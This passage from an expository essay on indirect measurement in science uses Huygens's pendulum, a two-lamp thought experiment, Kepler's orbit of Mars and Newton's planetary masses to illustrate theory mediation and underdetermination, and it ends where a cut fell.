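# Indirect measurement of hidden properties: reliance on theory and the separation of combined effects

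## What indirect measurement is and why it is difficult

Geophysicists estimate that the centre of the Earth is about 13 times as dense as water, although no one has ever weighed a piece of the core. The deepest borehole goes down a little over 12 kilometres, and the centre lies about 6,370 kilometres below the surface. Geophysicists calculate the density from measurements made at the surface, such as the time earthquake waves take to cross the planet. *Indirect measurement* means using properties that can be measured directly to calculate one that cannot.

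In his Stanford dissertation *Underdetermination and Indirect Measurement*, the philosopher of science Teru Miyake (2011) studied how scientists indirectly measured the distances of the planets, the masses and forces of the solar system, and the density of the Earth's interior. He identified two central problems. The first is theory mediation, which means that scientists can infer the hidden value from their observations only if some theory connects the two. The second is the combining of effects. What scientists observe is usually the joint product of several hidden causes, and they have to work out how much each contributed.

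### Accessible and inaccessible properties

Here, a property is *accessible* if people can measure it with confidence by the means available at the time, and *inaccessible* if they cannot. The exact position of a bullet in a living patient's leg was inaccessible in 1890 but accessible in 1900, because X-rays were discovered in between. A thermometer reading depends on a theory of how mercury expands, but people trust it because thermometers have a long record of agreeing with one another. When an indirect measurement becomes equally trusted, the property it measures becomes accessible, and scientists can use the result as a starting point for the next measurement. This is why Miyake speaks of a series of indirect measurements.

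Most objects of study can be measured at least in part. In *Underdetermination and Decomposition in Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, Miyake calls a system complicated if it has many parts with various properties and relations, and partially inaccessible if we can confidently measure only some of those properties and relations. The solar system in 1600 fit both descriptions, and so does the living brain.

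To infer the unknown parts of a system from the known ones, an investigator has to assume something about how the system fits together. Miyake (2013), in *Underdetermination, Black Boxes, and Measurement*, calls such inferences "black box measurement" and the assumptions they need "enabling assumptions". The measurement would be impossible without its enabling assumptions, whereas a correction for temperature or a worn scale improves a measurement that people could have made anyway.

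### Reliance on theory: the pendulum

The strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, written *g*, is the acceleration of a freely falling body, about 9.81 metres per second per second. Falls are quick and hard to time. George Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, a lecture course at Tufts University, describes how the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens faced this difficulty in October 1659. Huygens spent about a week trying to time a dropped ball against the swing of a pendulum, and concluded that he could not make the method precise. He then stopped dropping objects and used the pendulum alone to measure *g*.

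The theory he needed links the time of a swing to gravity. For a small weight on a light cord, swinging through a small arc, the time *T* of one full swing there and back is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where *L* is the length from the pivot to the centre of the weight. Rearranged, this becomes

g = 4π²L/T².

A pendulum 0.994 metres long takes 2 seconds for a full swing. The pendulum formula, g = 4π²L/T², then gives a gravitational acceleration of 39.48 × 0.994 / 4, or 9.81 m/s². The observer measured only a length and a time, and calculated the acceleration from them. A measurement is *theory-mediated* when its result follows from the observations only given a theory that connects the two.

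The theory assumes that the swing is small. A pendulum released 30 degrees from the vertical takes about 1.7 percent longer over each swing than the formula allows, so the same calculation gives 9.48. Smith puts the safe limit at about 4.5 degrees. The theory also assumes that practically all the mass sits at the end of the cord. If the cord and weight are replaced with a uniform metal rod one metre long, hung from one end, a full swing takes 1.64 seconds and the formula gives 14.7, which is 50 percent more than the true value. In both cases the length and time are measured correctly, and the error comes entirely from wrong assumptions about the pendulum.

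However, an enabling assumption need not be exactly true, as long as the error changes the result very little. The pendulum formula ignores air resistance, which affects every real pendulum. But Smith explains that the effects on the timing tend to cancel, because air delays the moment of greatest speed on the way down and hastens the moment of rest on the way up. Ignoring air therefore changes the result very little.

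Huygens measured gravity with two kinds of pendulum. In the first, the weight travelled in a horizontal circle and the cord swept out a cone. The time of one revolution depends on gravity and on the height of the pivot above the circle. In the second, curved metal cheeks bent the string to keep the weight on a cycloid, a curve along which wide and narrow swings take the same time. Both methods gave a fall of 15 Paris feet and 1.1 inches in the first second, and by Christmas 1659 Huygens had measured gravity to within a digit or two in the fourth significant figure.

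Smith considers this agreement important. The conical pendulum depends heavily on principles that Newton later stated as his first two laws of motion, while the cycloidal pendulum depends on them weakly, if at all. The two devices are also subject to different systematic errors (errors that push every reading the same way). Their agreement is therefore evidence for the theory behind them as well as for the measured value. Smith adds a check he calls stability, which requires the result to stay the same when the experimenter changes the pendulum's length.

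These checks are useful, but two measurements that share a false assumption can agree on a false result, as with the metal rod. Uniform rods of every length give 14.7, so changing the length does not reveal the error. A uniform rod whirled so that it traces a cone also gives 14.7 if the experimenter treats the rod as if all its weight were at the tip.

Pendulum measurements of gravity soon raised the problem of separating combined effects too. A pendulum that beat once a second in Paris was 440.5 lines long, a line being a twelfth of an inch. In the early 1670s the French astronomer Jean Richer found that at Cayenne, near the equator, he had to make it one and a quarter lines shorter, or about 2.8 millimetres. By the formula, gravity was a little under 0.3 percent weaker there. Huygens attributed the difference to the Earth's rotation, which tends to throw bodies outward, most strongly at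 the equator. Rotation accounts for about two thirds of it. The rest comes from the Earth's bulge at the equator, which puts the surface there farther from the centre. A pendulum responds to the total, so a more careful measurement at Cayenne could not have separated the two effects.

### Combined effects: two lamps behind a screen

A *combined effect* is an observed quantity to which two or more hidden causes contribute. Miyake uses the term *decomposition* for separating out each cause's contribution.

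Two lamps stand behind a frosted screen, and a meter in front of the screen records their total light. Call the light of the first lamp *a* and the light of the second *b*. The meter reads 10:

a + b = 10.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. The lamps might give 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 6.3 and 3.7. A more accurate meter would not help, because all of these pairs add up to exactly 10.

A different observation might help. The second lamp has a dial, which now stands at 1. The experimenter turns it to 2, takes this to mean that the lamp gives twice as much light, and reads 14 on the meter:

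a + 2b = 14.

Subtract the first equation from the second and *b* is 4, which leaves 6 for *a*. The decomposition has succeeded, or seems to have.

The 2 in the second equation is an enabling assumption about the dial, not a meter reading. Suppose the maker marked the dial badly, and at the second mark the second lamp gives only 1.5 times its original light. The second equation becomes *a* + 1.5*b* = 14, and the same two readings now give *b* = 8 and *a* = 2. The first lamp, which was the brighter of the two under the original assumption, now has a quarter of the light of the second. Both solutions match the readings exactly, but two equations in two unknowns nearly always have an exact solution, so an exact fit is no evidence that the weights are right.

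The natural next step is to collect more data, so the experimenter turns the dial to 3 and the meter reads 18. With three equations for two unknowns, the experimenter may now be able to detect a wrong assumption. The table compares three possible dials, using values of *a* and *b* calculated from the first two readings. The last column gives the *residual*, the difference between a model's prediction and the observed reading.

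| Light of second lamp at marks 1, 2, 3 (as multiples of b) | a | b | Predicted third reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 2 | 8 | 26 | 8 |

The third reading rules out the last dial but does not separate the other two. Any dial with even steps, so that the lamp gives 1, then 1 + *s*, then 1 + 2*s* times its original light, fits all three readings. The data fix only the product of *s* and *b*, which is 4. A fourth mark would not distinguish between these dials, because they all predict a reading of 22. If neither lamp can give negative light, *b* may still be anything above 0 and up to 10, which is almost exactly what the experimenter knew after the first reading.

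Applied mathematicians call the calculation from effects back to causes an inverse problem. The paper *Inverse problems* lists practical questions about such problems, including whether combining different indirect measurements of the same phenomenon has any advantage. For the lamps, the answer depends on which assumption is wrong. More turns of the dial will reveal uneven steps, but never even steps of the wrong size.

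The standard term for this problem is non-identifiability. A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if perfect, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, given the assumed structure. The sum of *a* and *b* is identifiable from the first reading alone, but neither is identifiable separately. Both are identifiable from two readings if the experimenter knows that the dial gives 1 and 2 times the light, but neither is identifiable from any number of readings if the experimenter knows only that the steps are even. A proof that *b* is identifiable assumes the structure is right, so it may not hold if the structure is wrong.

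The usual statement of error does not reveal a wrong assumption about the dial either. If each meter reading is off by a random amount, typically about 0.1, then the calculated *b* is typically off by about 0.14 and the calculated *a* by about 0.22. This *random error* shrinks with repetition. After a hundred readings at each mark, the figures fall to about 0.014 and 0.022. An experimenter who trusts the dial could then report 4.00 for *b*, give or take 0.01. But if the dial's true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the correct value is 8, and repeating the readings does not reduce this error.

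*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which parts a model should have and how they combine, rather than about the values of its parameters. The size of the dial's steps is one example. A more difficult one is an unsuspected third lamp with constant light *c*, which makes the readings a + b + c = 10 and a + 2b + c = 14. Even if the dial is correct, the 6 that the experimenter attributes to the first lamp is really *a* + *c*. Taking readings at more dial settings produces no residual that would reveal the third lamp.

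Outside physics, the weights are usually harder to determine. *Multiple Causation, Indirect Measurement and Generalizability in the Social Sciences* (1986) argues that social outcomes have many causes and depend partly on chance, so researchers struggle to match a general concept one-to-one with anything they can record. It proposes writing out an explicit causal model that includes the sources of measurement bias. This seems right but limited, because writing out the model lets critics question the weights but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

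### Underdetermination, and the search for new measurements

Philosophers call the experimenter's problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of the hidden system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The prices play the same role as the dial, and anyone who is wrong about the price of oranges will also be wrong about which combinations are possible.

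The encyclopedia distinguishes two forms of the problem, and the lamps exhibit both. Holist underdetermination arises because scientists test assumptions in groups, a point the encyclopedia traces to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. When a prediction fails, they cannot tell from the failure alone which assumption is wrong. The dial that runs 1, 1.5, 3 failed by 8 units, and an experimenter could remove that residual completely by changing only the 1.5 to 2 or only the 3 to 2. After these repairs, two rival accounts fit the same evidence equally well, which is contrastive underdetermination. Either form may be transient, lasting only until better evidence arrives, or permanent, if no possible evidence could settle the matter.

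How much a case of underdetermination should worry a working scientist depends on whether a sensible person would entertain the rival accounts. The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that others had greatly exaggerated the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that arguments for underdetermination treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. He has a point, since nobody needs to worry that a dial's steps follow the phases of the moon. But his complaint has little force against the possibility that the steps are even but the wrong size, which is an ordinary manufacturing fault.

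On the usual account, scientists escape this difficulty by deducing what each of several finished theories predicts and keeping the one that agrees best with observation. If two theories tie, they appeal to a virtue such as simplicity. Miyake finds "an undeniable arbitrariness" in that last step, and the lamp example supports him. A dial that runs 1, 2, 3 may be simpler than one that runs 1, 1.5, 2, but how the maker built the dial does not depend on which numbers we find simpler.

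Miyake asks which inaccessible property the candidate theories disagree about, and what assumption would let someone measure it, rather than which finished theory to prefer. New measurements can then settle what the old ones left open. Kepler, for example, separated the effects of the Earth's motion from those of Mars's to find distances that no one could observe directly. For the lamps, the property to measure is the light of the second lamp on its own. If the experimenter can cut the power to the first lamp, the meter will read 4 or 8, and either reading will rule out one of the two remaining candidate dials, which is more than any number of further turns of the dial would achieve.

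This is better than choosing by simplicity, and it fits scientific practice, since scientists spend much of their time finding ways to measure things. But it relies on enabling assumptions, as Miyake acknowledges, and he considers justifying them the main philosophical problem that black box measurement raises. The new measurement of the second lamp, for example, assumes that the lamp burns just as brightly when the first one is off. This assumption is false if the two lamps share a weak circuit.

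## Kepler: planetary distances from angles on the sky

Astronomers in 1600 could measure a planet's direction accurately but had no way to measure its distance. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, working without a telescope, had recorded the position of Mars over about twenty years with an uncertainty of around 2 arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across.) Johannes Kepler became his assistant in 1600, took over the records when Tycho died the following year, and worked on the orbit of Mars until 1605. He published the result in *Astronomia Nova* in 1609.

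### Why three systems fitted the same directions

Kepler had three systems to choose from. In Ptolemy's, from the second century, the Earth stands still and each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle. In Copernicus's, published in 1543, the Earth and the other planets go around the Sun. In Tycho's, published in 1588, the Sun goes around the Earth and the planets go around the Sun.

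Directions alone cannot decide between the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho. An arrow from the Earth to the Sun, followed by one from the Sun to Mars, leads from the Earth to Mars, and an observer sees only the direction of the end point. Copernicus kept the Sun still and Tycho kept the Earth still, but the arrows are the same. Ptolemy's system amounts to following them in the opposite order. The Sun–Mars arrow carries the centre of the epicycle around the Earth, and the Earth–Sun arrow carries Mars around the epicycle, so the end point is the same. Doubling the length of both arrows would not change what the observer sees either, because Mars would be twice as far away in the same direction.

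A follower of Ptolemy could double the length of the arrows for Mars without changing Jupiter's, because Ptolemy's system doesn't relate the size of one planet's epicycle to another's. For Copernicus and Tycho, the Earth–Sun arrow is the same for every planet, so it can serve as a common unit of distance. Kepler's distances therefore depend on the assumption that the planets go around the Sun.

Miyake points out that minor modifications could make the three systems indistinguishable by any observation then available. Kepler knew this, and called them "for practical purposes equivalent to a hair's breadth" (quoted in George Smith's lecture notes, *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, Tufts University, 2014). But as published, none of them fitted the observations well. According to Physics Today (2011), tables based on Copernicus misplaced Mars by nearly 5 degrees in 1593, about ten times the width of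 the Moon.

### Two inequalities, and a theory that was wrong but useful

Mars moves unevenly against the stars. Astronomers divided this unevenness into two parts, called inequalities. The *first inequality* repeats every 687 days, the time Mars takes to go once around its orbit. Mars appears to move about 40 percent faster in Capricorn than in Cancer, on the opposite side of the sky. In the *second inequality*, which repeats about every 780 days, Mars slows down, moves backwards for some weeks and then goes forward again.

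For Kepler, the first inequality came from Mars's own motion, at varying speed around an off-centre orbit. The second came from the motion of the Earth, which overtakes Mars on the inside every 780 days and makes it seem to move backward. Every observed direction of Mars combines the two effects. To find where Mars is in its orbit, an astronomer has to remove the effect of the Earth's position, which requires knowing the Earth's distance from the Sun as a fraction of Mars's. But to find that fraction from observations of Mars, the astronomer already has to know where Mars is.

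The problem goes away at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, and Mars lies in the same direction from both. Even a large error in the Earth's assumed distance from the Sun does not affect this direction. Kepler had twelve oppositions to work with, ten from Tycho and two of his own.

Kepler assumed that Mars moves on a circle and that there is an *equant*, a point around which it covers equal angles in equal times. Ptolemy had placed the centre of a planet's circle exactly halfway between the equant and the body from which he measured the motion, but Kepler used observations to determine where the centre lay. He also measured from the Sun itself, rather than from the centre of the Earth's orbit as his predecessors had, because he thought that a body, unlike an empty point, could move a planet.

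After about seventy rounds of trial and error on four of the oppositions, Kepler had an orbit with its centre 0.113 of a radius from the Sun and its equant 0.186. It predicted the other eight oppositions to within about 2 arcminutes. He called this his vicarious, or stand-in, hypothesis. It gave the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date, a direction no one could observe.

### Solving the triangle

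The Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle. In any triangle each side is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite it, so

(Sun–Earth) / (Sun–Mars) = sin(angle at Mars) / sin(angle at Earth).

Kepler used an observation of Mars from 5 March 1600. Astronomers state directions in degrees around the Sun's yearly path through the stars. From the Earth, Mars was at 119°13′ and the Sun at 355°46′, so the angle between them at the Earth was 123°27′. Mars's position was observed, while the Sun's came from Tycho's solar theory, which he had checked against many midday measurements.

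The angle at Mars is the difference between its direction from the Earth and its direction from the Sun. No one had observed the direction from the Sun, so Kepler took it from the vicarious hypothesis, which put Mars at 149°13′. The angle at Mars was therefore 30°0′. The sines of the angles at Mars and the Earth are 0.500 and 0.834. Their ratio is 0.599, so on that day the Earth was about three fifths as far from the Sun as Mars was. An error of 2 arcminutes in the assumed direction would change the ratio by only about 0.1 percent.

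To turn the ratio into a distance for Mars, Kepler needed the Earth's distance from the Sun that day. Tycho's theory gave 0.993 of the Earth's average distance, which puts Mars at 1.657 times that average. The same calculation for July 1593, when Mars was near the closest point of its orbit, gives 1.401. After small corrections for the tilt of the orbit, half the difference between the two distances is 0.128 and half their sum is 1.529. The centre of the orbit is therefore 0.128/1.529 = 0.084 of the orbit's radius from the Sun. If the Earth's distance were constant, the same observations would give 0.101.

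The vicarious hypothesis needed the centre of Mars's orbit to be 0.113 of the orbit's radius from the Sun. Kepler also checked this distance using how far Mars appears above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, and got between 0.080 and 0.099. This range includes 0.093, where Ptolemy's rule would have put the centre, halfway between the Sun and the equant at 0.186.

The hypothesis gave the right directions but the wrong distances. Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, which corrected the distances but made some of the directions from the Sun wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes. Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of only 10 arcminutes and could have ignored an error of this size. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations to about 2 arcminutes, so he concluded that Mars could not be moving on a circle with a fixed equant. He later said that these 8 arcminutes alone had led him to reform the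 whole of astronomy.

### Observing the Earth from Mars

The distances for Mars could be no more accurate than the assumed distance of the Earth, so Kepler turned to the Earth's orbit. Astronomers had always assumed that the Earth (or the Sun, if they thought the Sun moved) travelled at a steady speed on a circle, with the centre of the circle about 0.036 of a radius from the Sun (0.03584 according to Tycho). On this theory, the Sun seems to move unevenly through the year only because its distance from the Earth changes.

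Kepler suspected that the Earth really changes speed, as the other planets do. If so, the Sun's unevenness is itself a combined effect of changing distance and changing speed. Directions to the Sun determine little more than the sum of the two, much as the first meter reading determined only the sum of the two lamps. Kepler proposed halving the distance between the Sun and the centre of the orbit and letting a change of speed account for the rest of the unevenness. Where he expected the old and new theories to disagree most, they place the Sun only about 1 arcminute apart. Tycho disliked the change, and so did Kepler's correspondent David Fabricius. Their reluctance was reasonable, since the old theory already predicted the Sun's position as well as anyone could measure it.

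After 687 days Mars is back at the same place in its orbit, but the Earth is about 43 degrees short of completing its second orbit. By choosing observations separated by multiples of 687 days, Kepler could treat Mars as a fixed landmark and work out where the Earth had been.

Kepler first used observations from 30 May 1585 and 20 January 1591, three Martian years apart. Going by the dates, the Earth was 64°23′ from the line between its equant and Mars on both occasions, but on opposite sides. If the equant is also the centre of the Earth's circle, as the old theory held, the two triangles formed by the Earth, the equant and Mars are mirror images, and the angles at Mars must be equal. They were 36°51′ and 38°6′. By the sine rule, the Earth's distance from the equant was 0.611 of the equant's distance from Mars on the first date and 0.632 on the second, a difference of more than 3 percent.

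The equant therefore could not be the centre. Kepler calculated that the two were about 0.0183 of a radius apart, according to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026), a blog post on the history of astronomy. This is close to 0.0179, half of Tycho's figure. Kepler then used four observations from 1590 to 1595 to calculate the Earth's distance from its equant, which would be the same each time on the old theory. Kepler's Discovery's *Earth's Motion* gives distances ranging from 66,774 to 67,794, in units where Mars is at 100,000.

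Kepler next measured the Earth's distance from the Sun in the same way. He again set the distance from the Sun to Mars at 100,000 and got 67,467 for March 1590 and 66,429 for December 1593, when the Earth was near its closest point to the Sun. The difference is 1,038. An orbit with Tycho's eccentricity of 0.036 would give a difference of about 1,900, and one with half that eccentricity would give about 960.

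Not all of his results agreed this well. Smith's Tufts University notes report values from 0.0153 to 0.025, and add that a numerical error made the first argument look better than it was. Kepler adopted exactly half the traditional figure, 0.018, instead of averaging his results. This was an idealisation, but a sensible one given the scatter. With the centre halfway between the Sun and the equant, the Earth travels nearly 4 percent faster at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest.

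Two other measurements support the result without using Mars. Kepler compared the Sun's largest and smallest apparent diameters, whose ratio of 31 to 30 gives 0.0164. In 1655 the astronomer Giovanni Cassini confirmed the halving by measuring the Sun's image on the floor of the Basilica of San Petronio in Bologna.

### Back to Mars, and the ellipse

If a theory misplaces the Earth by 0.018 of its distance from the Sun, the predicted direction of Mars can be wrong by 2 degrees when Mars is half as far from the Earth as the Sun is. Diagonal Argument estimates that correcting the Earth's orbit cut the worst errors for Mars from about 5 degrees to half a degree. Smith's Tufts University notes put the remaining error at a few arcminutes, but they count the switch to measuring from the Sun itself as part of the same reform.

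After giving up the fixed equant, Kepler needed another rule for how fast Mars moves. He thought the Sun drove the planets, so he believed that a planet's speed was inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. The sums this required were laborious, so he replaced them with the approximation that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For the Earth, this *area rule* agreed with Tycho's solar theory to within 34 arcseconds.

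Kepler applied the area rule to Mars on a circular orbit and compared the results with the vicarious hypothesis, which he still trusted for directions. The two agreed at the nearest and farthest points and midway between them, but at the octants they again differed by about 8 arcminutes. The calculation put Mars 8′21″ too far ahead at one octant and 8′1″ too far behind at another. The area rule could hold only if the orbit enclosed less area at the sides, so it had to be narrower than a circle.

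Triangulated distances also put Mars inside the circle at the sides, by about 800 parts in 152,500, with an estimated error of 100 to 200. The distances were precise enough to rule out the circle but not to choose between ovals. Kepler tried an egg shape, which he approximated by an ellipse 858 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle. The errors at the octants were again about 8 arcminutes, but in the opposite direction.

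The obvious remedy was a halfway shape, an ellipse 429 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle. Kepler did not settle on it at once, partly because he wanted a physical reason for the shape. But he found a rule for Mars's distance from the Sun that matched his triangulated distances. Combining this rule with the area rule and the directions from the vicarious hypothesis gave the ellipse. Across 28 of Tycho's observations, the new orbit's error averaged less than 3 arcminutes and was always below 6.

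### Could two wrong orbits have supported each other?

Kepler used a false theory of Mars to correct the Earth's orbit, and then used the corrected orbit to replace the theory of Mars. Miyake thinks this success ultimately justified the assumptions. A better orbit for the Earth allowed a better orbit for Mars, which in turn allowed a better one for the Earth. Continued improvement of this kind is a good sign that the decomposition is on the right track. His dissertation, *Underdetermination and indirect measurement*, claims more cautiously that this success is part of the justification.

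The cautious version is easier to defend, because two wrong orbits can together fit the observations. The vicarious hypothesis misplaced the centre of Mars's orbit by about 2 percent of its radius, and Tycho's theory misplaced the centre of the Earth's by nearly as much. Anyone who tested the pair only at oppositions would have found agreement to about 2 arcminutes, because at opposition an error in distance lies along the line of sight. Kepler had considered such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* quotes him as writing that a false hypothesis yields the truth "only by chance and not always", when its error happens to be combined with another proposition that suits it.

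The two errors can be detected away from opposition. If Kepler has the position of Mars slightly wrong, his triangles will distort the Earth's orbit, and the distortion will change when he repeats the exercise with Mars somewhere else. To go unnoticed, the errors in the two orbits would have to compensate for each other at every combination of positions, which is much harder than doing so at twelve oppositions.

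Kepler ran a test of this kind using five observations with Mars in the same place. He assumed only the new orbit for the Earth and the period of Mars. One pair of observations put Mars at 1.66208 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun, and another pair put it at 1.66179. The directions differed by 1.4 arcminutes. With Tycho's eccentricity of 0.036, the pairs would not have given matching positions. This is good evidence that the new orbit for the Earth was at least nearly right, and it does not depend on the vicarious hypothesis.

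The argument for the exact ellipse is weaker. Smith warns that it may be circular, since Kepler needed the area rule to get from an oval to an ellipse, and much of the evidence for the area rule was that it led to the ellipse. The triangulated distances help because they assume neither the area rule nor the ellipse, but they were too rough to single out one oval. Smith argues that Kepler could still adopt the area rule as a working hypothesis, which let him get more evidence out of the same observations. That seems right, but it doesn't justify believing the rule. In the decade after 1609, almost no one except Kepler adopted both the ellipse and the area rule.

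The method also assumes that Mars goes around the Sun, and no amount of refinement could test this assumption. In Ptolemy's system, the centre of the epicycle returns to its place every 687 days, but Mars does not. Kepler showed that in that system the same observations and trigonometry describe the epicycle, whose point of steady motion is off-centre by a corresponding amount. Because the calculation succeeds in both systems, Miyake's argument works well for the sizes and shapes of the orbits, but not for the assumption that made the distances measurable.

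Miyake compares Kepler's procedure with bootstrapping, Clark Glymour's account of how scientists use one part of a theory to test another. *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances in Our Planetary System* (Norton 2018) treats planetary distances as a case in which hypotheses let evidence support conclusions it could not support alone.

### What the triangles left open

Kepler claimed to have refuted Ptolemy, and Miyake counts this as partly overcoming the underdetermination. The success was only partial because a follower of Ptolemy could still adopt Kepler's improvements by giving Mars, Jupiter and Saturn epicycles that each copied the Sun's orbit, off-centre by the same proportion. This would leave three coincidences unexplained. Kepler admitted that the step from the epicycle of Mars to the orbit of the Sun rested on "a probable argument only".

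Kepler's triangles did not show whether Copernicus or Tycho was right. The planets go around the Sun in both systems, so every triangle has the same sides and angles in both, and Kepler's ellipse fits either. More accurate directions to the planets would not have helped. The triangles also did not give the size of the solar system, because they gave every distance as a multiple of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which no one had measured reliably.

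Kepler thought physical causes would decide between the systems. He proposed that the Sun rotates and sweeps the planets around with something like magnetism, and he argued that the looping path of Mars in the other two systems was physically implausible. He conceded that much of this was conjecture, and the magnetic theory turned out to be false. Newton later provided better grounds for choosing when he worked out from the orbits how strongly the Sun and the planets pull on one another.

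## Newton and his successors: masses and forces from orbits

By 1680 most astronomers accepted Kepler's ellipse but disagreed about how a planet moves along it. According to Smith's *Closing the Loop*, an essay on three centuries of research on gravity, Isaac Newton knew seven ways of calculating a planet's position, all using an ellipse. Kepler and the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks placed the planet on the ellipse by the area rule, while Ismaël Boulliau, Vincent Wing and Nicolaus Mercator each devised a geometrical construction, and Thomas Streete used Boulliau's. Horrocks and Streete also used each planet's orbital period to calculate its average distance from the Sun, since Kepler had found that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. The others took the distances from observation.

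All seven methods were accurate to about 5 arcminutes, and none fully matched Tycho's observations. Astronomers therefore had no good reason to prefer any one method, and they still could not show whether the Earth or the Sun moves. In *Underdetermination and indirect measurement*, Miyake treats these as two separate cases of underdetermination. He argues that Newton resolved both by working out which forces act in the solar system and where they come from.

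### Every planet pulls on every other

In December 1684 Newton had a nine-page tract on orbits registered with the Royal Society. Soon afterwards he added a paragraph explaining why none of the existing methods could be exactly right. If the Sun and the planets pull on each other, the Sun must move a little. The planets must also pull on one another, so no planet travels in an exact ellipse or follows the same path twice. Newton wrote that calculating all these motions together "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind".

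Every orbit therefore combines the effect of the Sun's pull, which accounts for nearly all of it, with the smaller effects of every other body. Because the true path is too complicated to describe exactly, several different rules will always fit it to any given accuracy. Smith reads the whole of Newton's *Principia* (1687) as a response to this difficulty.

Newton asked under what conditions each rule would hold exactly. Under his theory, the area rule would be exact if the only force on a planet pointed towards the Sun, but the theory gave no such conditions for the rival constructions. A departure from the area rule therefore indicates that some other force is acting, whereas a departure from Boulliau's construction may mean only that the construction fits badly.

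Newton also chose inferences that tolerate small errors. Suppose that the Sun's pull varies as some power *n* of the distance, so that *n* is −2 if doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. Newton proved that in a nearly circular orbit the angle from one farthest point to the next is

angle = 360° / √(3 + n).

If *n* is −2, the angle is exactly 360 degrees and the orbit stays where it is. If *n* were −2.01, the angle would be 361.8 degrees, and the farthest point of Mars's orbit would advance by 1.8 degrees every 687 days. Astronomers observed no advance nearly that large, so the exponent had to be very close to −2. A small error in the measured angle produces only a small error in the exponent, so the inference works even though the orbits are not exact ellipses.

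### The mass of a planet from its moon

A body that goes around a circle of radius *a* in time *T* accelerates towards the centre at a rate of 4π²a/T². If gravity causes this acceleration and weakens with the square of the distance, the rate also equals μ/a², where μ stands for the strength of the central body's pull. Setting the two equal gives

μ = 4π²a³/T².

A moon's orbit gives the strength of its planet's pull, and the planet's orbit gives the strength of the Sun's. If the strength of a body's pull is proportional to its mass, dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the masses:

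planet/Sun = (a³/T² of the moon) / (a³/T² of the planet).

Callisto orbits Jupiter at a distance of 1.883 million kilometres every 16.69 days, so its a³/T² is 2.397 × 10¹⁶ km³/day². Jupiter orbits the Sun at 778.5 million kilometres every 4,332.6 days, which gives 2.513 × 10¹⁹ km³/day². The ratio of these values puts Jupiter's mass at about 1/1,049 of the Sun's.

The ratio of Jupiter's mass to the Sun's can be calculated without knowing any distance in kilometres. Astronomers measure the size of Callisto's orbit as an angle, which gives it as a fraction of Jupiter's distance, and Kepler's work gave Jupiter's distance as a multiple of the Earth's. If every distance in the solar system were twice as large, both terms of the ratio would be eight times as large and the ratio would be the same. In the last edition of the *Principia*, Newton put Jupiter's mass at 1/1,067 of the Sun's, within 2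 percent of the modern value.

The Earth's mass was harder to calculate, because astronomers knew the Moon's distance as a multiple of the Earth's radius but did not know the Sun's distance reliably in the same unit. With modern distances of 384,400 kilometres for the Moon and 149.6 million for the Sun, the formula gives the Earth about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass. Newton's figure was 1/169,282, about twice as large, because he had the Sun much too close and the formula uses the cube of its distance. Placing the Sun a fifth closer reduces that cube to 0.512 of its modern value and gives about 1/169,000.

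Mercury and Venus have no moons, so astronomers had to infer each one's mass from its effects on other planets. Smith reports that until the age of spaceflight they inferred the mass of Venus mainly from a small irregularity in the motion of Mars. To isolate the effect of Venus, they had to subtract every other planet's effect on Mars. They then checked the resulting mass against the effects of Venus on Mercury and the Earth.

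Orbits give only the product of a body's mass and *G*, the constant that sets the strength of gravity everywhere. Astronomers can therefore use them to compare Jupiter's mass with the Sun's, but not to find either mass in kilograms. That requires measuring the gravitational pull of an object of known mass, as Henry Cavendish did in a laboratory in 1798.

### Does the Sun feel the planets' pull?

Callisto's orbit measures how strongly Jupiter pulls, which is not obviously the same as how much matter Jupiter contains. Newton connected the two through his third law of motion, which holds that when one body exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal and opposite force on the first.

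Write m for mass and *r* for the distance between Jupiter and the Sun. The force on Jupiter is its mass times the acceleration that the Sun gives it, m(Jupiter) × μ(Sun)/r². The force on the Sun is m(Sun) × μ(Jupiter)/r². If the two forces are equal, then

μ(Jupiter)/μ(Sun) = m(Jupiter)/m(Sun),

and the ratio of the pulls is also the ratio of the masses. Newton, in *Concerning the motion of bodies with centripetal forces mutually attracting each other*, a section of the *Principia*, simply asserts that attractions are "always mutual and equal, by the third law".

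Roger Cotes, who was editing the second edition, questioned this step in March 1713. People knew the third law from collisions and stretched ropes, where the bodies touch or something visible connects them. But if some unseen fluid pushes Jupiter towards the Sun, the reaction acts on the fluid, and the Sun need not be pulled. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought a whirlpool of fluid carried the planets around, and the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler was still looking for evidence of such a fluid in the 1770s.

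Newton answered that anyone who objects to a result drawn from experience must base the objection on an experiment or phenomenon, not on "a mere Hypothesis". He later turned this into a rule of reasoning, under which investigators should treat such results as true until new phenomena require a correction. This is a weak reply to Cotes, who was asking what phenomenon had shown that the third law applies here.

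Biener and Smeenk argue that Cotes's "two globes" objection exposed two measures of the quantity of matter in Newton's reasoning, each tied to a different view of what matter is.

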